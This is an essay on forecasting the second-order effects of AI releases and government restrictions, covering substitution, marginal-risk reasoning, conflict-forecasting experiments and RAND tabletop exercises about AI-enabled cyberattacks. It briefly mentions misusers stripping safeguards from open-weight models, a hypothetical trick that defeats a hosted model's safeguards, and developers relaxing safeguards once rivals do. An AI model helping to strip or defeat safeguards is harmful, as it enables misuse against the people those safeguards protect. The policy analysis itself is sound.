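# Anticipating the second-order effects of AI releases and of restrictions on AI developers

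## What second-order effects are and how they arise

A first-order effect is what happens directly when a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system or a government restricts the company. A second-order effect is what happens because others respond to the release or restriction, including any later consequences of those responses. Suppose a company releases a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its customers find more flaws, which is a first-order effect. A rival then rushes out a similar model with weaker safeguards, and criminals who could not get access to the original use the rival's model, which is a second-order effect.

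Some writers use the term more narrowly. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) applies "second-order harms" to damage that follows from AI's promised benefits, mainly job losses and economic upheaval, which could lead to a violent backlash. The wider sense suits releases and restrictions better, because people often respond to a system long before it delivers any benefits.

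A release may have second-order effects even if nobody uses the new system. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which two parties, Alice and Bob, choose language models to bargain, negotiate or persuade for them, while a regulator chooses the rules of the market. Each release adds one model to those they can choose from. Across more than 50,000 before-and-after comparisons, a release commonly changed the outcome or the regulator's choice of rules. In a pattern the paper calls the "Poisoned Apple", neither party ends up using the new model, but its availability makes the old rules a poor choice. The regulator then changes the rules, and one party gains while the other loses. Restrictions on technology could make this worse, since a release could also change which restriction the regulator picks. The mechanism is plausible,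 but the frequencies mean little outside the simulation because no real regulator calculates the best rules after every release.

### Forms of release and restriction

How people can respond to a release depends a good deal on how much control the developer keeps. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that turn an input into an output, and anyone who has them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may download and use freely. Three forms of release cover most of the cases that matter here.

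A developer can release a model to selected users only. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that defend software early use of its Mythos model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages. A developer can also offer a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The public uses it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Or the developer can publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

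The first two forms are reversible in that the developer can switch off access or push a correction to every user at once, though this does not undo what users have already done, and attackers still know about any flaws they have found. An open-weight release is not reversible. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The company also cannot see who abuses an open model or trace the abuse to a source. A developer in doubt therefore keeps more options by waiting, although this also delays the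 benefits of openness.

Restrictions come from outside the developer, and they differ in what they act on. A licence requirement obliges a supplier to get permission before it provides a model, a chip or a service. A suspension stops access that users already have, as when Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in June 2026 after a US order. These categories can overlap, since that order was legally a licence requirement, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. A purchasing ban forbids certain buyers to use a product that remains on the market. The Pentagon imposed one when it named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and an appeals court upheld it in September 2026. The ruling covers Defense Department work, not the federal government as a whole, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Chip limits act further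 upstream, on the processors that developers need to train and run models.

On paper, a government can reverse all four. In January 2026, for instance, the US government moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Courts can reverse them too. Anthropic won in California over one Pentagon designation but later lost in the appeals court over a parallel one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had to win only once.

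Responses to a restriction are harder to reverse than the restriction itself. When the Pentagon announced its ban, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). A handover like that results in new contracts, new software and newly trained staff, which remain if the Pentagon lifts the ban.

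### How others respond

Users who lose access to an AI system can switch to another, an effect called substitution. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* summarises an Agence France-Presse report that industry sentiment turned sharply towards open-weight models after the US government limited access to leading closed ones. Sentiment is weaker evidence than usage, but the shift is in the expected direction. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the awkward question for policymakers of whether restricting one provider controls the capability or only determines who has to look for it elsewhere.

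Other users keep using the restricted system by evading the rule. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes US trade and sanctions measures against conduct that, according to the government, involved fraudulent API access and smuggled chips. Evasion and substitution call for different forecasts because substitution takes users away from the restricted firm, while evasion leaves it with users it cannot identify.

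Rivals may imitate a release. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, US laboratories also published open-weight models, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes. This timing is consistent with imitation but does not prove it, since a laboratory can have several reasons to publish a model's weights.

States can retaliate against another state's restrictions. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that a US ban on Chinese open-weight models would invite retaliation. It compares the ban to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, but that comparison illustrates higher prices and lost markets abroad, so the warning about retaliation is only a prediction.

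States also write new rules, often quickly. Australia barred DeepSeek products from federal-government systems in February 2025, a month after R1 came out, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. New rules can also respond to evasion or workarounds. In November 2026, a US rule on computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad closed what Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls a gap in the earlier chip controls.

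People who expect to be attacked can prepare, as the members of Project Glasswing do when they use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Finding more flaws helps defenders only if someone repairs them before attackers find them too.

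Finally, customers can lose trust in a supplier, or in the country that governs it. RUSI argues that the June 2026 cut-off showed allied users how they could lose a leading model overnight, and expects a stronger push for home-grown AI. It mentions a new European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British industry plan for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Plans of that size take more than a few weeks to draw up, so the cut-off can hardly have started them, though it may well have won them supporters.

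### Marginal risk

How much effect a release or restriction has depends on what people can already get. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. It is a counterfactual measure because it compares the world with the release to the world as it would have been without it. Absolute risk is the total, including the risk that would exist without the release.

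Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the idea the centre of a method for judging open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out what defences exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
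5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess research on cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, and found it insufficient to show how much open models added to the risk. That finding has dated more than the steps have, because it concerned the models of early 2024. By July 2026, several developers no longer ruled out a "high" level of biological misuse risk from their models, according to Bengio and colleagues.

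A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. A new model may help an attacker slightly more than last month's model and far more than a search engine. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look acceptable while the total risk grows. If each of ten releases adds 3 per cent to the risk left by its predecessors, the total ends up 34 per cent higher. A fixed historical baseline avoids this problem, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

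An AI release can have second-order effects when other developers consider marginal risk, meaning the risk their models pose relative to competitors' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, reviewed the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred to marginal risk, explicitly or implicitly. This could let a company lower its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework allowed this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI's safeguards stayed more protective than the rival's.

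Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can check such conditions from outside, because it seldom knows exactly how capable a rival's model is or what safeguards it has. They add that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people exposed, so a second careless product does further damage. One defector could also lead several companies to relax their safeguards at the same time. This seems the most worrying form of imitation, since each company could defend its own step as small.

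Restrictions, likewise, prevent only the harm that people cannot cause by other means. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) used this reasoning against the June 2026 order, arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the form of the argument is sound.

### A worked example in invented units

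A restriction that looks protective can do net harm because of substitution. The calculation below shows how, using invented units and numbers.

Suppose a government orders a developer to withdraw a hosted model whose misuse was causing harm *h*. A share *s* of the misusers switch to a substitute that is *e* times as effective for their purposes, and the rest give up. Harm of *hse* remains, so the withdrawal avoids *h*(1 − *se*).

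The model also had defensive uses, which prevented harm *b*. A share *t* of the defenders switch to a substitute of relative quality *q*, and the rest go without. They keep a benefit of *btq* and lose *b*(1 − *tq*). Withdrawal therefore reduces net harm only if

*h*(1 − *se*) > *b*(1 − *tq*)

The table sets *h* at 100, *b* at 60 and *q* at 0.9 throughout.

| Invented case | *s* | *e* | *t* | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net harm |
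|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most misusers switch, half the defenders do | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 28 | 33 | rises by 5 |
| Half of each group switch | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55 | 33 | falls by 22 |
| Most of each group switch | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28 | 16.8 | falls by 11.2 |
| Most misusers switch, to something better for them | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −4 | 33 | rises by 37 |

The top two rows differ only in how readily misusers switch, but their results have opposite signs. The sign changes at an *s* of about 0.74. The withdrawal in the top row fails because misusers find a replacement and many defenders do not. Heavy substitution alone does not make a restriction fail. If defenders switch as readily as misusers, to a substitute that serves both equally well, the sign depends only on whether *h* is larger than *b*, and here it is.

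That could easily happen. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* infers substantial switching costs from the fact that customers keep paying several times the price of open models, and some of them need a supplier they can hold to account, which a lone attacker doesn't need. But Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, which should hold back poorly equipped attackers. They add that open weights also benefit defenders, since a security team can run such a model on its own machines.

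An *e* above 1, as in the bottom row, is quite possible. A hosted model has filters and staff who can ban an abuser. If the ban pushes misusers to an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards and use it without being monitored, so it might serve them better even if it is slightly weaker.

Some evidence is available on the quality of substitutes. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and other open-weight models did about as well. If test scores carried over to real misuse, *e* would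 be close to 1 in that field. The gap was wider in hacking. In June 2026, RUSI still saw the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw as an advantage of closed models. A forecaster therefore needs a separate *e* for each kind of misuse of a model.

The calculation covers only users at a single point in time. It leaves out what rivals, governments and customers later decide to do, which a substitution formula can't predict. A competitor may release a stronger model to win the customers who lost access, which would raise both *e* and *q*. The government may extend its restriction to the substitutes, which would lower *s*, or another government may retaliate. Customers who have lost trust may stay away after access returns, so part of *b* would never come back.

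### Conflict analysis

In conflict analysis, an analyst studies a dispute to foresee the parties' decisions and any escalation. They ask who the parties are, what each wants and fears, what each can do, and how each would respond to the others. The methods range from mathematical models to role-play.

Many second-order effects arise among a handful of governments and companies that have partly opposed interests and watch one another closely. Forecasters have too few past cases of this kind to rely on statistics. The Pentagon's purchasing ban, for example, came out of a dispute that began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. An estimate of lost sales would capture the ban's direct effect. To foresee the rest, a forecaster would have had to ask whether Anthropic would sue, which competitor would take over the work, and what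 contractors who had built on Anthropic's models would do.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China to build AI with broadly human ability. Root starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In his version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two sides settle on sabotaging each other. Decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first all make the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that threaten both sides and build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of the technology.

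The result depends on the payoffs he assigns, as in any such model. The model also has only two players, whereas many of the responses described above came from companies, customers and third countries.

Some second-order effects involve no adversary. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems with tightly connected parts, failures interact in ways that nobody can foresee. A flaw in a popular open-weight model could spread this way through every product built on it. Conflict analysis helps little with such failures because it is meant for cases where somebody makes a choice. Most of the evidence on how well its methods predict those choices comes from disputes unrelated to AI.

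## Controlled tests of methods for forecasting decisions in conflicts

Most of the experiments on predicting what the parties to a dispute will decide come from Kesten Green, who began the work at Victoria University of Wellington, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. They found that experts who simply think about a conflict predict its outcome hardly better than chance, while groups of students who act out the conflict predict it correctly about six times in ten.

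Green and Armstrong compared four methods. In unaided judgement, a forecaster reads about the case and picks the most likely outcome. In the game theory method, game theorists do the same but can draw on their theory. In structured analogies, experts list similar past cases and rate how similar each one is, and a fixed rule turns the ratings into a forecast. In simulated interaction, people play the parties, and their decision is the forecast.

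### How the experiments worked

The researchers tested forecasters on real conflicts with known outcomes. To hide those outcomes from the forecasters, they chose obscure cases or changed the names, and they discarded answers from anyone who recognised the case. In one conflict, Iraq and Syria massed troops on their border in 1975 after a new Syrian dam cut the flow of the Euphrates. Forecasters had to say whether Iraq would declare war, bomb the dam or get more water. In another, American football players threatened to strike unless the team owners gave them 55 per cent of gross revenue. Others included a hostile takeover bid between two telephone companies, a nurses' pay dispute in New Zealand and a sit-in by Dutch artists who wanted government support.

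Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, used descriptions of eight conflicts, each no more than two pages long and accompanied by a list of three to six possible decisions. They measured accuracy as the share of forecasts that matched the decision the parties actually made. Random guessing would average 28 per cent accuracy across the conflicts.

### Results

Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), compared all four methods. Twenty-one game theorists made 98 forecasts. Forty-one experts on conflict, working alone, made 96 forecasts by unaided judgement and 60 with structured analogies. In the simulated interactions, 492 role players produced 105 decisions. Forecasts by game theorists and by unaided experts were right about a third of the time, compared with 45 per cent for structured analogies and 62 per cent for simulated interaction.

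The journal papers give slightly different figures because they count slightly different sets of forecasts. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports that 46 per cent of forecasts from structured analogies were correct, compared with 32 per cent from unaided experts. The paper's 2004 draft bases these percentages on 97 and 106 forecasts respectively, including some that experts made together, whereas the thesis counted only those they made alone. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports that 31 per cent of 101 forecasts from 23 game theorists were correct. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, using the later counts.

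| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Football pay | 25 | 18 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 36 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
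| Euphrates dam | 33 | 50 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

Combining several forecasts of the same conflict helps a good method much more than a poor one. When Green took the most common decision among the simulations of each conflict, it was right for seven of the eight conflicts, while the most common forecast among the game theorists was right for three. The simulated decision was wrong only for the artists' sit-in, where the government gave in and the role players usually settled on something close to that.

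Experts using unaided judgement were little better than students at forecasting decisions in conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by students. The experts were right 32 per cent of the time and the students 29 per cent. Experts with less than five years' experience did slightly better than those with more (36 against 29 per cent). People who came to the researchers' talks had expected experts to score 45 per cent. Green and Armstrong suggest that conflicts involve too many moves and countermoves to think through, and that experts seldom get the prompt, clear feedback they would need to improve.

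Experience did seem to help experts who drew analogies from it. Among those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 per cent of forecasts were right, almost as many as in the simulations. This figure is less certain than the overall 46 per cent because it comes from a subset of the 97 forecasts. Such experts may also be hard to find for a new kind of event.

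Advisers often tell forecasters to imagine themselves in the other side's position, which would take much less effort than a simulation. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested this advice on nine conflicts. In an earlier version of the paper, 27 naval postgraduates, who counted as experts, got 31 per cent of their 101 forecasts right. Another 103 students got 33 per cent of their 107 forecasts right. The researchers first described this as no improvement on guessing and later as a small one, a difference that hardly matters in practice. When groups of novices acted out the same nine conflicts, 60 per cent of their decisions were correct. The benefit seems to come from the interaction, in which role players have to respond to other people's reactions instead of inventing every reaction themselves.

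### How to run a simulated interaction

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes the role-playing procedure. The organiser writes a description of the conflict, a short account of each role and a list of possible decisions. Each player receives one role and adopts it before reading about the conflict. The players then form groups with one person in each role. Each group for the nurses' dispute had two managers, two union representatives and a mediator.

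The players put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. They could talk privately and improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts in the description. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, a rule that imitated a new employment law. A session ended when the group reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. Each player then marked the listed option that matched the group's decision or, if the group had not finished, the decision they thought it would have reached.

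Each group's decision is a single forecast, so the organiser repeats the exercise with new groups and takes the most common decision. Of the 22 groups that played the nurses' dispute, 18 reached the same settlement as the real parties.

It is less clear how carefully an organiser needs to choose the players. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends people who are somewhat similar to those they represent. Green mostly used whichever students he could get. For the steel investment, he gave some groups a "natural leader" as chairman and put people with quantitative skills in the financial and planning roles. Five of those eight groups were right, compared with five of the nine groups without this casting, but these are too few groups to show whether casting helps. He also ran the nurses' dispute with two groups with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators.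 Neither group had agreed after an hour and a half, but both picked the real settlement when he asked how their talks would have ended.

The cost is modest for a government or a large company. Green estimates that ten simulations, each with six players, cost about as much in total as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description. This assumes that a student's hour costs a sixth of an expert's.

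Persuading people to believe the result may be harder. In 1999, New Zealand's government split its remaining state electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives role-play the managers of the generating companies. The executives ignored the result because their behaviour in the game was so different from how they thought the market should and would work. One of Contact Energy's managers later told Green that the game had been right. This is one person's recollection, but the game is the nearest thing in Green's work to a forecast made before the event.

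### How to use structured analogies

People already forecast from past cases, but Green and Armstrong suspect that forecasters stop looking once they find a case that supports their view. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Critics objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

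Green and Armstrong's procedure makes experts look further and takes the final forecast out of their hands:

1. The organiser writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes if feasible.
2. The organiser recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet worrying about how close they are.
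4. The expert lists the similarities and differences between each analogy and the target, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list that is closest to what happened in the analogy.
5. The organiser applies a rule. In the experiments, the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating became that expert's forecast. If two analogies tied, the outcome with the most support among the expert's analogies won.

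Here is how this could work for an AI release. Suppose a developer has released a hosted model, and researchers report a simple trick that defeats its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. What will the government do within a month? The organiser offers four options:

- A: take no formal action
- B: agree a repair with the developer while the model stays available
- C: limit who may use the model
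- D: order the developer to withdraw it

The table gives invented answers from five experts. The brackets show the similarity rating and the matching option.

| Expert | Analogies | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaw in a banking app (7, B); airliner with a design fault (4, D) | B |
| 2 | Medicine with a new side effect (6, C); toy that injured children (6, D); contaminated baby food (3, D) | D |
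| 3 | Flaw in home internet routers (8, B) | B |
| 4 | Encryption software with military uses (7, C); airliner with a design fault (5, D) | C |
| 5 | None | None |

Expert 2 has a tie at 6, which D wins by two to one if support means the number of analogies that point to an outcome. Expert 5 contributes nothing. B is the most common forecast across the experts, with two out of four, so the organiser would predict a negotiated repair. The rule only picks a winner, so this split doesn't mean B has a 50 per cent chance.

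The choice of rule changes the forecast here. If the organiser added up all the ratings instead, D would win with 18 points, against 15 for B and 13 for C. Three experts thought of a product that a government had grounded or withdrawn, but only one of them ended up forecasting a withdrawal. Green and Armstrong accept that many rules are reasonable, so an organiser should choose one before seeing any answers.

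The description also matters because the experts would have good reason to lower their ratings for toys and baby food if the model had open weights. A government can recall those products but not downloaded weights.

### How strong the evidence is

Simulated interaction was more accurate than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally accurate, this would happen by luck about once in 256 times, so the advantage is worth taking seriously even though, as Green acknowledges, eight conflicts is a small sample. The role-players' lack of expertise does not explain the difference, because students who used unaided judgement were right in 31 per cent of 354 forecasts, about half the rate of the students who played roles.

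The case for structured analogies is weaker. They were more accurate than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts, but much of the gain came from the football and Euphrates cases. Without those two, the averages are 36 per cent for structured analogies and 31 per cent for unaided experts. The method also produced no forecast in about three attempts in ten, because the experts could not think of an analogy. Green and Armstrong counted these 44 answers as unaided judgement. They were slightly more accurate than the other unaided forecasts, so counting them this way did not inflate the method's advantage. Anyone using the method on an unfamiliar kind of event should still expect some experts to find no analogy.

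Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes earlier tests by Armstrong on five cases, in which role players predicted 56 per cent of decisions correctly and people giving opinions 16 per cent. Three of those cases (the artists, the supermarkets and the football players) reappear in Green's work along with their 36 simulations, so the later totals include some of the same successes. But role players' accuracy averaged 66 per cent on the five conflicts that Green added, so the result does not depend on the old cases.

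Green and Armstrong dropped one case from the later comparisons, the only one in which game theorists had done better than role players. In that case, a drug company's board had to decide how to respond when regulators wanted a drug off the market. Game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84 per cent of the time and role players 76 per cent. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, excluded the case because the role players were all on the same side and had nobody to negotiate with. This is sensible, and he had already argued that role playing suits conflicts in which the parties interact, but the exclusion cut the game theorists' average from 37 to 28 per cent. If he is right, a simulation adds little when one organisation makes a decision alone.

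Both researchers were testing methods they favoured. Armstrong had promoted role playing since the 1970s and supplied much of the data for Green's 2002 paper. With the editor's permission, he also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. He then wrote a commentary that judged the study sound. Armstrong disclosed all this and asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

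Armstrong argues that the design, if anything, favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, could take as long as they liked and knew that Green would publish their names, while many role players were students in a class. That is a fair reply, but in the 2002 study the game theorists spent just under 40 minutes on each conflict on average, and Green found no evidence that they had built formal models. The study therefore tested the judgement of people who know game theory. A formal model, such as Root's model of the race between the United States and China, might do better or worse.

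The fixed lists of options are the biggest difference from real forecasting. Researchers drew up most of them after the conflict had ended, so they could include something close to the real outcome. In a live dispute, the parties may do something that nobody thought of. Even with hindsight, the lists were imperfect. For three of the eight conflicts, most of the five people Green asked thought that no option fully matched what had happened. They also scored each option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. Forecasts from simulated interaction averaged 6.6, those from game theorists 4.3 and random choices 4.1. Giving credit for near misses therefore doesn't change the ranking of the methods, but nobody knows how any of them would do without a list.

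Green wrote in 2005 that he could find no comparisons of these methods on real conflicts apart from his own and Armstrong's. Independent replications of the simulations are still hard to find. The finding about experts has some outside support from work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Green and Armstrong cite. In that work, 20 experts did no better than chance at forecasting foreign-policy conflicts.

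### Forecasting the effects of government policies

Other researchers have tested structured analogies on a different problem, predicting how many people will respond to a policy. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) used two schemes from an EU country. One paid students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Fifty-five experts forecast five quantities, such as the share of eligible students who would buy a laptop and the number of weeks until half of them had taken part.

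Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and another 20 used a simplified form of structured analogies in which they made the final forecast themselves. Ten used the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The last five met in a restaurant for three hours, listed and rated analogies, and argued until they agreed. Compared with unaided judgement, accuracy improved by 8.4 per cent with analogies, 27 per cent with Delphi and 54.4 per cent in the discussion group.

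The gain from analogies was small, perhaps because the experts recalled only about one each. Those who recalled two or three tended to do better, which fits Green and Armstrong's result for experts with several analogies. The simplified version also left out the fixed rule, so the study did not fully test the original method.

The large gain for discussion was measured in a single group of five experts. They debated a forecast rather than acting out a conflict as role players, so their success does not confirm that simulated interaction works. It is also hard to reconcile with Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration did not help experts who used analogies. Some of Delphi's advantage may come from the people in the group, because their first answers, made by unaided judgement, already beat those of the unaided group on four of the five questions.

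Later studies listed by RePEc, an index of economics research, cover large construction projects and long-term economic forecasts, which are not conflicts either. This work is relevant to forecasting quantities, such as the share of users who will switch to another model after an AI release or restriction, which is similar to the share of students who will buy a laptop. The conflict experiments are relevant to forecasting decisions, such as whether a government will retaliate.

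Forecasters should be wary of experts' confidence when estimating quantities such as how many users will switch. Nikolopoulos and colleagues asked experts for ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the true figure. When the experts used unaided judgement, their ranges contained it only 38 per cent of the time on average. Forecasters should therefore test experts' answers against a much wider range than the experts give.

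## Structured games about AI crises

In a structured game about an AI crisis, people take roles and respond to a fictional emergency as it unfolds. These games closely resemble Green's simulated interactions, but most organisers run them for purposes other than forecasting.

Some organisers want to find neglected effects. One player's good idea is enough for this, if somebody checks it afterwards. Others want to rehearse a response, so that officials learn in advance whom they would have to call and which powers they lack. Prediction is the most demanding use because it requires evidence that people decide in real crises as they do in games. Green had such evidence for his role players, who were correct about six times in ten, but the organisers of AI games have no comparable record.

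### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND took the format of its AI games from its older security work. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND researchers had used the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to information warfare in 1995. They ran the 1995 exercise, about a conflict with Iran, six times in five months and revised it as they went.

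*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version of the game. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours and need no preparation. In the reported runs, players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their post but don't have to imitate the person who holds it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

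In turn 1, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government wants, what it could do and what might follow. In turn 2, the expert returns with later news, which is usually worse. The players decide what to recommend now and reconsider their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

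Notetakers record all this. After several runs with different players, RAND's analysts compare the notes to look for the questions on which recommendations depended, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they wanted to have ready.

Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal of these games as "not prediction but preparedness". In autumn 2025 he counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise. The total has since grown to hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

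Girven's modesty suits the format, because all the players are on the same side and rival companies and foreign governments appear only in the briefings. The organisers also write the scenario for both turns in advance. As in the drug company case that Armstrong excluded, the players have no opponent to negotiate with. A Day After exercise can therefore show how officials might respond to a crisis, but the organisers decide how everyone else responds.

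### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND's European exercises come closest to the problem of releases and restrictions. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played members of a Cabinet.

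In turn 1, criminals were using a fictional advanced model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so ministers had some leverage over it. In turn 2, a competitor appeared with an equally capable open-weight model that had few safeguards. The ministers' leverage was now of little use, because pressure on FlowGPT's developer would not stop criminals from using copies of the competitor's model. In terms of the earlier worked example, criminals who switched would have a substitute with an *e* of at least 1.

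The officials disagreed about whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem that had grown. This debate took time they could have spent responding, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree in advance on what counts as a crisis.

They also struggled with the government's own stake in FlowGPT. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company that the state regarded as a strategic asset. Funding the company gave ministers leverage over it, but also a reason not to use that leverage. The organisers wrote this dilemma into the story, but forecasters should allow for it when a government decides to support a national AI company, because it is easy to overlook.

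No participant could judge independently how dangerous the model was. The government relied on what the developer chose to disclose, which might be biased. Participants asked for technical staff who could evaluate models and for regular channels of information from developers. Public funding and procurement could give governments the leverage to obtain that information.

Opinions varied on how to protect critical infrastructure, and suggestions included restricting access to the model and staging mock attacks on important systems. National agencies had no overall picture of which systems were exposed, so ministers could not decide what to protect first. The officials wanted agencies to carry out systematic reviews before a crisis. They also found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

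Cooperation with allies raised the question of whether governments should share intelligence about the attacks only within a small trusted group or broadly, even with potential adversaries. Negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so the participants asked for international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting improvements.

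Officials in almost any crisis exercise would probably ask for more information, clearer thresholds and better communication. These requests are more persuasive when they are tied to a specific failure in the game, such as officials being unable to decide which systems to protect first.

The open-weight rival depends more on its designers' choices than any other feature of the scenario. They made it as capable as FlowGPT. If it instead trailed FlowGPT by as much as Bengio and colleagues estimate that real open models trail closed ones, restricting FlowGPT might give defenders several months to repair their systems, and ministers might find the restriction more worthwhile. Open-weight launches did follow the US order of June 2026, but the game cannot show whether restrictions cause such launches, because the rival appears in turn 2 by design.

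### Blame, biology and the race with China

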